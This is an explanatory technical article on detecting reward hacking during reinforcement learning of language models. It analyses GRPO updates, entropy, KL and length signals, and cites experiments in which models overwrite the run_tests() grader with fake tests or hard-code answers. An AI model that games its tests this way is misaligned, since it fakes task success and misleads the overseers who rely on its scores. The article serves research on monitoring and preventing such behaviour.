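# Early warning signs of reward hacking in reinforcement learning training runs

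## Reward hacking during training and what counts as an early warning

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a scorer grades them, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Reward hacking occurs when the score rises without the model doing the task. The problem is older than language models. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent learning a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course, not for finishing. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats, and scored on average 20% more than human players without finishing the race.

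Training a language model with reinforcement learning produces measurements at every step, such as how certain the model's word choices are, how long its answers run, and how far it has drifted from its starting point. Engineers plot these hoping that one will change before the damage is done. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to such training, puts the warning at 30 to 100 steps before the reward curve visibly breaks. But that figure covers failed runs in general, and a successful hack usually sends the reward curve up. Whether a measurement warns of hacking depends on what it measures and on which moment in the run counts as the hack.

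### One training step

The model being trained is called the policy, and it defines a probability distribution over responses to any prompt. Each training step begins with the policy sampling a group of responses, called rollouts, for every prompt in a batch. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), a study of coding runs, used 16 prompts with 16 rollouts each by default, or 256 rollouts per step.

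A scorer then gives each rollout a number, the proxy reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of scorer: a reward model fitted to human preferences, another language model acting as judge, and a program such as a test suite. All three stand in for the true reward, the quality the developers want, which is usually too resource-intensive or too vague to compute during training.

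Next comes the comparison within each group. The most common recipe is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token in the rollout receives the same advantage, so the update makes all of them more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

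In the runs of Deng and colleagues, code earns 0.5 for compiling and 3 more for passing. Suppose all sixteen rollouts for a prompt compile and only one passes. The group mean is 0.69 and the standard deviation 0.73, so the passing rollout gets an advantage of +3.87 and each of the others gets −0.26. If eight pass, the advantages are +1 and −1. If all sixteen pass, or none do, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes no learning signal, a weakness of GRPO that *RePO* (2025) points out. A lone success has such a large advantage because the formula divides by the standard deviation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes more generally that advantages are larger on questions where nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. The formula doesn't take into account how a rollout earned its reward, so a lone rollout that passes by cheating gets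 the same +3.87 as a lone correct solution.

The training program then changes the weights to favour tokens with positive advantages. It clips the ratio between new and old token probabilities to limit how far one batch can push the policy. The GRPO objective also subtracts a penalty, $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the policy and a reference policy, normally a frozen copy of the starting model. *DeepSeekMath* set $\beta$ to 0.04, and Deng and colleagues used a default of 0.001. Hugging Face's open-source training library now sets $\beta$ to zero by default and logs KL only when $\beta$ is nonzero, according to its manual page, *GRPO Trainer*, so runs that use the defaults have no KL curve to watch.

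After the update, the changed policy samples the next batch.

### A model that writes its own tests

*Steering RL Training* built an open coding environment for studying reward hacking, in which a model can replace the function that grades it. Each prompt contains a LeetCode programming problem, such as finding the median of two sorted arrays, and a note that the solution "will be evaluated by calling a function called run_tests()". The prompt does not show that function. If the response defines its own `run_tests()`, the new definition overwrites the real one and the grader runs it instead.

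Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, used or attempted this exploit in 0.09% of responses before training. The exploit became dominant within about 80 to 100 steps in every run the project observed without countermeasures. Some of the fake test functions returned without checking anything. Others printed the test values instead of comparing them, or contained wrong test cases that matched the model's wrong output. The trained models hacked about 79% of the time on evaluation problems with the loophole.

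In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) define a hack as a single rollout with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. Their task was an arithmetic puzzle whose true answer a short program can check, so they could apply this definition exactly. Wang and colleagues cite a definition from Skalse and colleagues that applies to the policy as a whole, under which hacking is the regime where optimising the proxy lowers the expected true reward. The two definitions can give very different results. If the average true reward holds steady, a run may contain a hundred hacks per step under the rollout definition and none under the policy definition.

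Even the rollout definition is ambiguous when a response solves the problem and also includes a rigged `run_tests()`. *Steering RL Training* classifies such responses as correct answers with an attempted hack, while Deng and colleagues, working with the same loophole, count them as hacks. The share of hacks in a run can therefore depend on which classification is used.

### The signals people watch

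Policy entropy measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are. Over the $T$ tokens in a batch of rollouts, with $c_t$ the text before token $t$ and $v$ running over the vocabulary,

$$H = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v}\pi(v\mid c_t)\,\log \pi(v\mid c_t)$$

An entropy of zero means every next token is certain, while an equal chance of two tokens gives 0.69 nats. Because this entropy is an average over all tokens, a decision that takes only a few tokens, such as whether to begin a function named `run_tests`, can change completely while the average barely moves.

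KL divergence from the reference policy measures drift:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

KL divergence measures how much more probable the policy's own responses are under the policy than under the starting model, on a log scale. At 3 nats, a typical response has become about twenty times more probable. Training code estimates KL from sampled tokens. *DeepSeekMath* uses the estimator $\rho - \log\rho - 1$, where $\rho = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi$ for a token, and this is never negative. KL values from different studies are comparable only if they use the same units. A drift of 0.01 nats per token is 4 nats for a 400-token response, so longer answers raise the per-response figure even when drift per token stays the same. The reference model can also change during training. In an iterative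 variant of GRPO that *DeepSeekMath* describes, each round starts by setting the reference to the current policy, which resets the KL to zero.

Any learning changes the policy, so rising KL is normal. The growth rate over the last $k$ steps, $(\mathrm{KL}_t - \mathrm{KL}_{t-k})/k$, is meant to distinguish a sudden jump from ordinary progress.

Mean response length is the total number of generated tokens divided by the number of rollouts. It is the easiest signal to measure because it doesn't require access to model internals. But a length limit can keep the mean from rising. Both coding projects above capped responses at 1,536 tokens, so it helps to report the share of responses cut off at the cap alongside the mean.

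Reward variance splits into two parts that behave quite differently. For prompts $q$,

$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[\mathrm{Var}(r\mid q)]}_{\text{within prompts}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_q(\mathbb{E}[r\mid q])}_{\text{between prompts}}$$

The standard deviation of reward over a whole batch doesn't show whether GRPO can learn from it, because GRPO learns from differences in reward within each group of samples for the same prompt. With a pass-or-fail reward and sixteen prompts, a policy that always passes eight and always fails the other eight has a batch standard deviation of 0.5, but GRPO learns nothing because all the variation is between prompts. The standard deviation is also 0.5 if the policy passes every prompt half the time, though in that case all the variation is within prompts and every group contributes. An older version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*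 defined `reward_std` as the average standard deviation within groups, while the current library computes a quantity of the same name over the whole batch. *What Broke & Why* interprets a collapse in reward standard deviation as a sign that rewards no longer vary within groups, but the batch-wide version can stay at 0.5 when that happens. The current library separately logs a better indicator, the fraction of samples whose group has zero spread.

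Spread among reward models requires several scorers. If $K$ of them grade the same response, the spread is the standard deviation of their scores:

$$s(x,y) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(r_k(x,y)-\bar r(x,y)\big)^2}$$

In Wang and colleagues' account of hacking, strong optimisation pushes the policy towards responses unlike those in the scorer's training data, where the score stops tracking quality. Little constrains separately trained scorers to agree on such responses, so their grades should differ, which is the reason for watching the spread. If the scorers share a blind spot, they will agree and be wrong. The test suite in the `run_tests()` example returns a single verdict, so there is no spread to watch unless someone adds more scorers.

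### First exploit, takeover and downturn

"The run started hacking at step 90" could describe three different events.

The earliest event is the first exploit, when any rollout first uses the loophole. Its timing depends mostly on sampling. If 0.09% of responses attempt the exploit and each step samples 256 responses, the Qwen model in *Steering RL Training* would make its first attempt around step 5. EleutherAI, a research group working on estimates of very small hacking probabilities, notes that a run is very unlikely to produce a reward hacker if the hack rate is small enough relative to the number of responses in the run. At 256 responses per step, a 200-step run has about 51,000.

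Takeover is the step at which exploits dominate the batch. Some studies define this as half of all rollouts, others as the point where hacks outnumber correct answers. Takeover can come long after the first exploit. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) gave a small language model a hidden bonus for using an arbitrary word in its stories. A word present in 1.56% of stories at the start reached half of them in 18 steps, one at 0.31% took 45 steps, and one at 0.16% was still just short of half at step 100. Factors other than starting frequency also affect the timing. In the coding runs of Deng and colleagues, a policy with a higher initial hack rate sometimes reached takeover later, and changing the prompt order, the learning rate or the number of rollouts per prompt changed when takeover occurred for the same starting policy.

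The downturn is the step at which true performance peaks and begins to fall. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, report coding results that clearly show it. The pass rate on the flawed training tests rose to 0.86, while the pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12. The hack rate rose towards 0.65 over the last sixty steps. Before outright hacks became dominant, solutions that passed the training tests but only partly satisfied the complete tests became more common, so partial solutions can also lower true quality. Khalifa and colleagues observed that some models began cheating after their true reward levelled off, while others abandoned correct solutions as cheating increased.

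True performance may also never fall. It is the policy's average probability of really solving each prompt, so an exploit can lower it only by displacing correct answers. For example, a policy that solves 60 of 100 problems with 90% reliability and never solves the other 40 has a true performance of 54%. If it starts using the exploit every time on those 40, the proxy pass rate rises from 54% to 94%, but true performance stays at 54% because the exploit replaced only failures.

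GRPO reinforces cheating most strongly on problems the model cannot yet solve. If one rollout cheats and the rest of its group fail, the cheat gets an advantage of +3.87. If fourteen rollouts solve the problem honestly, one cheats and one fails, the cheat earns the same reward as the honest solutions and its advantage is only +0.26, a fifteenth as large. Deng and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why hacking took over sooner when easy prompts came first. They suggest that this order concentrates the hard prompts later in training, where correct rollouts are too rare to compete with the hacks. Prime Intellect found that its planted word reached half of responses in 38 steps when the official task was nearly impossible, against 77 steps for a version the model could steadily improve on. In that experiment the word also spread on tasks the model had mastered, taking 47 steps on one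 of them, because the bonus was added to the task score.

The flat line may later fall, because habits learned on some prompts spread to others. Late in some *Steering RL Training* runs, responses that combined a correct solution with a rigged test gave way to plain hacks, which caused a delayed downturn. Even if the line stays flat, the loophole may have kept the policy from learning to solve some of those 40 problems. Detecting this requires a comparison run with the loophole closed.

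### Early for one event, late for another

A leading signal changes before the event it is meant to predict, a coincident signal changes with it, and a lagging signal changes after it. Turning a signal into an alarm requires a rule fixed in advance, such as "entropy below 0.2 nats". Lead time is the training step of the event minus the step of the alarm, so a positive value is the number of steps of warning. An alarm is false if no hack follows within a stated window.

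Each of these labels depends on more than the signal itself. In a hypothetical 300-step run, the entropy alarm fires at step 90.

| Event | Step | Lead time of the alarm | Kind of signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First exploit | 5 | −85 steps | lagging |
| Takeover (half of rollouts) | 92 | +2 steps | coincident |
| Downturn in true performance | 150 | +60 steps | leading |

A paper that measured true performance could accurately report sixty steps of warning. But an engineer who stopped the run at the alarm would still find the exploit in nearly half the rollouts, and would have to return to a much earlier checkpoint to remove it. The alarm's two-step lead over takeover means little, because a team that checks rollouts for hacks only every ten steps cannot tell which came first.

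If the exploit in this run appeared only on problems the policy never solved, takeover would still come at step 92, but true performance would not fall. A study that defines the hack by a fall in true performance would then have to count the step-90 alarm as false.

If there is no limit on the time between an alarm and the hacking it is meant to predict, any alarm in a run that eventually hacks counts as a success, even one that fires at step 1. Testing the same alarm on runs that stay clean addresses this, and such runs are not hard to find. When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models with reinforcement learning without first fine-tuning them on example solutions, only two learned to cheat. The other six improved at the real task, and their entropy, KL and length curves could be used to count false alarms.

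## What the mathematics of policy updates predicts for each signal

A small calculation shows how early each signal could move. Suppose that on every prompt, a policy either uses an exploit, with probability $p$, or does something else. The exploit earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, as on a problem the policy cannot yet solve honestly. All prompts are alike, so $p$ is also the expected hack share. Whether a signal gives early warning then depends on how fast $p$ grows and how visibly the signal changes while $p$ is still small.

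### From reward to a change in probability

Training changes $p$ through its logit, $L=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which can take any real value. The logit is −6.9 when $p$ is 0.001 and zero when $p$ is 0.5. The slope of $p$ with respect to $L$ is $p(1-p)$, so the same change in the logit moves $p$ much more when $p$ is near 0.5 than when it is near 0 or 1. Raising the logit by 0.1 adds about 0.0001 to a $p$ of 0.001 and about 0.025 to a $p$ of 0.5.

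The plain policy gradient moves the logit in the direction that raises expected reward. Expected reward here is just $p$, so the expected change is

$$\Delta L \;\propto\; \frac{dp}{dL} = p(1-p)$$

The same form holds with many behaviours. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives the gradient for one behaviour's logit as its probability times the gap between its reward and the average reward. For the exploit, which has probability $p$, the gradient is $p(1-p)$. The factor $p$ appears because training learns only from responses the policy samples.

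GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of reward within the group. In a very large group the mean is $p$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which gives the advantage in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026):

$$A = \frac{r-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \Delta L \;\propto\; \sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

At $p=0.001$, the normalised push is about 32 times as large as the plain one. Using it amounts to maximising $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of $p$, and *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) likewise finds that GRPO optimises a monotone rescaling of the success probability. Because $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ increases with $p$, normalising changes the speed of training but not the optimum.

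But real groups are small, which greatly reduces the average push for rare exploits. If a fraction $k$ of a group used the exploit, the push on the logit equals the group's standard deviation, $\sqrt{k(1-k)}$. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) builds on this identity and treats the square-root law as its large-group limit. At $p=0.001$, nearly every group of sixteen has $k=0$ and gives no push, so the average push is 0.0039, compared with 0.032 in the limit.

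### How long a rare exploit stays rare

Under the square-root law, $p$ grows at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p)\,\frac{dL}{dt} = c\,\big[p(1-p)\big]^{3/2}$$

where $c$ depends on the learning rate and other settings. Integrating gives the time needed to get from $p_1$ to $p_2$:

$$c\,(t_2-t_1) = \left[\frac{2(2p-1)}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\right]_{p_1}^{p_2}$$

The bracketed expression is −63.2 at $p=0.001$, −19.7 at 0.01, −5.3 at 0.1 and zero at 0.5. An exploit that grows from 0.1% to 50% of all rollouts therefore spends about 69% of that time below 1% and about 8% between 10% and 50%. If takeover comes at step 100, roughly when *Steering RL Training* reported it from a similar starting rate, the exploit reaches 1% at step 69 and 10% at step 92.

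An exploit's takeover ends more abruptly when groups are smaller. The table shows what share of the time from 0.1% to takeover the exploit spends in each range.

| Hack share | GRPO, very large groups | GRPO, groups of 16 | Plain policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | 69% | 88% | 89% |
| 1% to 10% | 23% | 10% | 9% |
| 10% to 50% | 8% | 2% | 1% |

The plain column also applies to Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits the division by the standard deviation. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) shows that Dr. GRPO's expected update for a group of size $G$ is $(G-1)/G$ times the plain gradient, so group size has little effect on the update.

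These are averages, and the exploit's growth is uneven early in a run. At $p=0.001$, a group of 16 rollouts contains an exploit 1.6% of the time, and a batch of 256 contains one about 23% of the time, so the exploit gets no reinforcement in roughly three steps out of four. One run may draw an exploit at step 1 and another at step 12. The first run stays ahead because reinforcement makes the exploit more common, so it is sampled more often. This helps explain why Deng and colleagues found that repeated runs of the same recipe reach takeover at different steps.

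The formula also gives the effect of sampling more rollouts per prompt. When the exploit is rare, a group contains exactly one rollout that uses it with probability close to $Gp$, and the standard deviation of rewards in such a group is $\sqrt{G-1}/G$. The expected push is the product of the two, $p\sqrt{G-1}$, so going from 16 rollouts to 64 roughly doubles it. Deng and colleagues varied the number of rollouts over the same range and found that more rollouts can make takeover happen earlier, which they attribute to a greater chance of discovering the hack.

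Prime Intellect's planted words offer a rough check on the slow start. The most common word took over in 18 steps. Scaled from that figure, the square-root law predicts 41 and 57 steps for the two rarer words, while the plain law predicts 84 and 161. They took 45 steps and a little over 100. Both results fall between the two predictions, and the rarest word's result is further from the square-root prediction, as expected with small groups. But the rewards in that experiment included a task score as well as the bonus, so the agreement is only limited evidence.

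### What each signal shows on the way

We can now write each signal as a function of $p$. The table assumes that $p$ starts at 0.1%, and its first row uses the large-group law with takeover at step 100.

| | $p=0.01$ | $p=0.1$ | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training step | 69 | 92 | 100 | 108 |
| Reward variance, $p(1-p)$ | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Groups of 16 with any spread in reward | 15% | 81% | nearly 100% | 81% |
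| Entropy of the choice (nats) | 0.056 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| KL from the start (nats per response) | 0.014 | 0.37 | 2.76 | 5.89 |

Every number below the first row can be calculated from the hack share $p$ alone. None of these signals can respond to the exploit before exploit rollouts appear, and a signal can precede takeover only if it becomes distinguishable from noise while $p$ is small. Some signals rise earlier than others. At a hack share of 10%, the entropy of the choice has reached 47% of its value at takeover and reward variance 36%, compared with 20% for mean reward and 13% for KL.

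In a batch of 256 rollouts where half pass honestly, chance alone moves the mean reward by about 0.031 from one step to the next. If hacks replace only failures, a 1% hack share adds 0.01 to the mean, a third of the noise, and a 10% share adds 0.1, which is large enough to see. Averaging over nine steps would cut the noise to a third, but the exploit already accounts for more than half the batch nine steps after it reaches 10%.

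**Reward variance** has the additional problem that it can rise or fall as hacking increases, depending on what else the policy can do. With a pass-or-fail reward, the variance on a prompt is $R(1-R)$, where $R$ is the chance of passing by any route. If honest solutions already pass 70% of the time, hacks that replace failures push $R$ further above one half, so the variance falls from the start. If nothing passes honestly, the variance rises until hacks bring $R$ to one half. These changes can cancel when averaged over a batch that contains both kinds of prompt.

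**Entropy** collapses late. The entropy of the choice between exploiting and not exploiting is

$$h(p) = -p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$$

and this peaks at takeover. It is back to 0.33 nats only at step 108, and to 0.056 nats at around step 131, when 99% of rollouts use the exploit. An alarm that waits for this quantity to fall will sound after the exploit has won. Even the peak adds only 0.0017 nats per token to the average over a 400-token response.

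The entropy of whole responses contains more than the choice. Writing $H_e$ for the entropy among exploit responses and $H_o$ for the entropy among the others,

$$H = h(p) + p\,H_e + (1-p)\,H_o$$

If the exploit is a short stock phrase and honest attempts vary widely, $H_e$ is much smaller than $H_o$, and total entropy can fall from early on. But the decline is proportional to the hack share, so when hacks are 1% of the batch, it is as hard to see as their other effects on batch averages. $H_o$ also falls during ordinary learning, where an empirical law relates rising reward to falling entropy. An early drop in measured entropy is therefore weak evidence of an exploit.

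**KL divergence** splits in the same way, into drift in the choice between kinds of response plus drift within each kind. Neither part can be negative, so the KL row in the table gives lower bounds. For an exploit that began at 0.1% of rollouts to reach half of them, the policy must have moved at least 2.76 nats per response from its starting point. If the true KL is below 0.37 nats, the same exploit has not passed 10%. A high KL does not show that an exploit has spread, because learning to solve the problems also produces drift. Overoptimization curves, which plot true reward against KL, need a trusted scorer for this reason. The bounds also apply only to a single exploit with a known starting rate. If ten different exploits each reached 5%, each would require less drift than one exploit that reached 50%.

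Mean response length and the average spread among reward models are weighted averages, so they change linearly with the hack share $p$. Suppose exploit responses average 500 tokens and the rest average 400. The mean rises by 1 token at a 1% hack share and by 10 tokens at 10%. If lengths have a standard deviation of 150 tokens, the mean of 256 responses has a standard error of about 9 tokens, so even the 10-token rise could be ordinary variation.

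Batch averages can hide rare exploits that are visible in individual rollouts. At a hack share of 1%, a batch of 256 contains at least one exploit 92% of the time. At step 69 in the table, 31 steps before takeover, the batch averages have hardly changed, but a check that recognises an exploit in a single response could already find one. With groups of 16, this check could find an exploit about 12 steps before takeover.

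### What the two-behaviour model leaves out

The policy also learns real solutions during training. If we add a third behaviour, a correct solution with probability $q$ that also earns 1, the updates to the logits of the exploit and the solution are proportional to $p(1-R)$ and $q(1-R)$, where $R=p+q$. If the policy begins by solving a problem 10% of the time and exploiting it 0.1% of the time, the solution's logit gets an update a hundred times as large as the exploit's. As $R$ approaches 1, both updates vanish and the exploit stays rare. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* illustrates how the starting policy shapes training, and calls one such pattern "rich-get-richer" dynamics.

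**Clipping** can slow the last part of an exploit's rise. With a clip range of 20%, an update stops pushing a token's probability upward once it has grown by about a fifth since the batch was sampled. If the exploit depends on one such token, it needs roughly 34 batches to go from 0.1% to 50%, including about 9 to go from 10% to 50%. An alarm set at 10% would then leave more time than the groups-of-16 column allows. But if training makes only one update per batch, clipping has no effect, because the new and old probabilities are equal when it computes the gradient.

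**The KL penalty** looks like a brake, but at common settings it is very weak. In the two-behaviour model the penalty's pull balances the GRPO push when

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \beta\,(L-L_0)$$

where $L_0$ is the starting logit. Holding an exploit that began at 0.1% to half of all rollouts takes a $\beta$ of about 0.29, some seven times the setting in *DeepSeekMath* and nearly 300 times the default of Deng and colleagues. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) analyses GRPO with the reference model included and shows that, under mild assumptions, the probability of success converges to a fixed point above the reference model's own. "Success" there means a reward of 1, so the guarantee of improvement covers a successful exploit as readily as a correct answer.

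**Generalisation between prompts** is probably the most important omission. The two-behaviour model treats all prompts as alike, but in a real run an exploit takes hold on some prompts before others, which smooths the rise in the overall hack rate. Beigi and colleagues saw the hack rate climb over about sixty steps, far more gradually than the table of times would suggest. Generalisation also means that a prompt's starting rate does not determine whether the exploit takes hold on it, because reinforcement on one prompt can raise the exploit's probability on another that has never produced it.

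Deng and colleagues built a simulator that tracks the probabilities of correct, hacking and other responses for each prompt. It samples rollouts from these probabilities, normalises reward within each prompt as GRPO does, and then updates the logits. Learned coefficients control how far an outcome on one prompt shifts behaviour on all the others. After fitting the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, they used it to predict the median step at which hacking would take over for eight unseen recipes on a 4-billion-parameter model. The predictions were off by 11.3% on average, while estimates from five actual runs of each recipe were off by 23.5%, which reflects how much repeated runs vary.

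The fitted coefficients also identify the prompts from which hacking spreads most. In a second environment, where the policy could see some of the tests, the top-ranked prompt asked for the number of ways to colour a grid. The sampled response listed answers for three grid sizes and returned zero for everything else. Hard-coding of this kind was at first much rarer than ordinary wrong code that happened to pass the visible tests, but it came to dominate training, so a prediction based on counts of early failures would have picked the wrong behaviour.

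### From one exploit to any trait

The factor $p(1-p)$ does not depend on GRPO. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a general account of how any trait changes in one training step and arrive at the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let $s$ be a response's score on the trait, $T$ the average score, and $\omega$ the factor by which the step multiplies the response's probability. Then

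$$\Delta T = \underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}(\omega,s)}_{\text{selection}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]}_{\text{transmission}}$$

The transmission term covers traits whose score can change while the text stays the same, such as a pattern in the model's internal activations. If the text alone settles whether a response is a hack, that term is zero. Setting $s=1$ for exploits and $s=0$ for everything else turns the equation into

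$$\Delta p = p(1-p)\,(\bar\omega_{\text{exploit}}-\bar\omega_{\text{other}})$$

When the hack share is 0.001, a step that doubles the probability of every exploit adds only 0.001 to it. The hack share therefore rises slowly at first unless the updates favour exploits by an enormous factor.

The equation also explains one source of false alarms. A trait can spread without being rewarded itself if it occurs in responses that are rewarded. Soubki and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers, while each prompt included another person's suggested answer. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the models ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in testing. The covariance, summed over the run, closely matched the measured change. Response length could rise in the same way in a run without reward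 hacking if longer answers happened to be correct more often. But computing $\omega$ requires the probabilities from after the update, so the equation can explain a change only after it has happened.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an attempt at forecasting. Before reinforcement learning started, the company scored a few dozen groups of responses and measured two things for each behaviour: its frequency $\pi$, and its advantage $g$, the number of within-group standard deviations by which its reward exceeded the alternatives. The predicted change in the behaviour's logit is

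$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\kappa\eta\,g\,\pi(1-\pi)$$

with $\kappa\eta$ a learning constant fitted on one completed run. For an exploit that earns 1 where everything else earns 0, $g$ is $1/\sqrt{\pi(1-\pi)}$, and the equation reduces to the square-root law. If $g$ stays fixed at its starting value, the growth has the plain-gradient shape instead. That is the more realistic case when other differences between responses account for most of the spread in reward.

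The equation predicted whether a misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions, using only measurements from step 0. Reflection AI used it to design filters and reward changes to reduce needless markdown and heavy use of templates. Predicting the direction correctly before a run helps identify which behaviours to watch, but it is a much easier test than predicting the step at which a misbehaviour takes over.

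A companion equation, which predicts that reward grows in proportion to the within-group standard deviation, was tested more broadly. Across 318 runs, its predictions correlated at 0.79 with the realised gains of reward components, compared with 0.46 for a simpler predictor, the best reward the starting model could reach in several attempts. Although the equation predicts total reward gains well, it can be badly wrong about the timing of a rare behaviour. For a single pass-or-fail exploit, it predicts almost no slow start. The exploit would spend only 9% of the time to takeover below a frequency of 1%, and about 62% between 10% and 50%. The equation also predicts that Prime Intellect's three words would reach half of all stories after 18, 20 and 20 steps, which is far from what happened.

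Teun van der Weij and colleagues from four organisations published Trait Selection Decomposition in December 2026. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) describes it as a formal framework that breaks the change in a trait's rate into the training pressures that cause it and measures each one. The two-behaviour model has a single pressure, the exploit's higher reward on the prompt where it occurs. A decomposition is more useful when several pressures act together, for instance when a trait earns reward in some environments and only occurs alongside it in others. Experiments across several training pipelines and models confirmed the framework's account of how trait rates change. These results support it as an explanation of why a trait spreads, but they don't show that it can give warning a known number of steps ahead.

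Under the framework, more varied training at a fixed amount of computation should favour strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward itself. A model with identical prompts could not produce this prediction. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, formalised a similar intuition, on the condition that what the policy learns in one environment transfers to the others. If it does, a general habit of looking for what the grader rewards could grow while each particular exploit remains too rare to show in its own environment's averages.

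## KL divergence in experiments with a known true reward

In the two-behaviour model, the only firm use of KL divergence was to rule out takeover by an exploit with a known starting rate when the divergence was low. Testing whether high or rising KL divergence predicts a fall in true performance requires an experiment in which the true reward can be measured throughout the run.

### Proxy and gold reward models

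In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, and then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy. They never trained the policy on the gold score, so that score could serve as the true reward.

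The experiments used two optimisation methods. The first was reinforcement learning with PPO, the algorithm GRPO was adapted from, with no KL penalty in most runs. The second was best-of-n sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the weights. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is $\log n - (n-1)/n$.

With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, these curves fitted the gold score, measured from the starting policy:

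$$R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d) \qquad\qquad R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Each method has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Roughly, $\alpha$ is the gain per unit of distance and $\beta$ is how quickly that gain erodes. In reinforcement learning, a single $\alpha$ fit every proxy size, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxies grew. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to $n=1{,}000$ (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted results up to $n=60{,}000$ (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning curve cannot be right very close to zero distance, where its slope is infinite.

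Setting the derivative to zero gives the peaks. For reinforcement learning,

$$\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R^* = \beta d^*$$

and for best-of-n,

$$\alpha - 2\beta d = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R^* = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

In a hypothetical reinforcement learning run with $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.2$, the gold score peaks 1.48 above its starting value at $d^*=e^2=7.39$, a KL of 54.6 nats. It returns to its starting value at $d=e^3$, or 403 nats. If $\beta$ were 10% smaller, as it might be with a slightly better reward model, the peak would move to 106 nats. Because the KL at the peak depends exponentially on $\alpha/\beta$, a KL limit taken from one reward model can be badly wrong for the next.

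The curves are also quite flat near their peaks. With $x=d/d^*$, the gold score as a fraction of its peak is $x(1-\log x)$ for reinforcement learning and $x(2-x)$ for best-of-n, for any values of the coefficients.

| KL as a multiple of KL at the peak | ¼ | ½ | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold score, reinforcement learning | 85% | 95% | 100% | 92% | 61% |
| Gold score, best-of-n | 75% | 91% | 100% | 83% | 0% |

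A reinforcement learning run that reaches twice the KL at which the gold score peaks has lost only 8% of its best gold score. A rough KL limit can therefore still be useful if it is of the right order of magnitude. The proxy score doesn't help find the peak, because it keeps rising roughly linearly with $d$.

The true reward peaked at almost the same KL for policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters optimised against the same reward model. But reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain, and Gao and colleagues concluded that KL should not be used to compare the two methods.

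### Later work on the curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left the effect of the amount of preference data without a clean formula. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their model each response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation $\sigma$. The training data hold $M$ comparisons, and a response has probability $p$ of being a possible answer to a given prompt. Any policy within a KL budget $K$ then gains at most

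$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The second term comes from a counting argument. $M$ comparisons include at most $2M$ responses, and the best of $N$ independent normal draws lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean. Once $K$ passes roughly $\log(pM)$, the data contain no more information, and further drift can only fit the proxy's mistakes. The formula bounds the gain but does not by itself imply the later fall.

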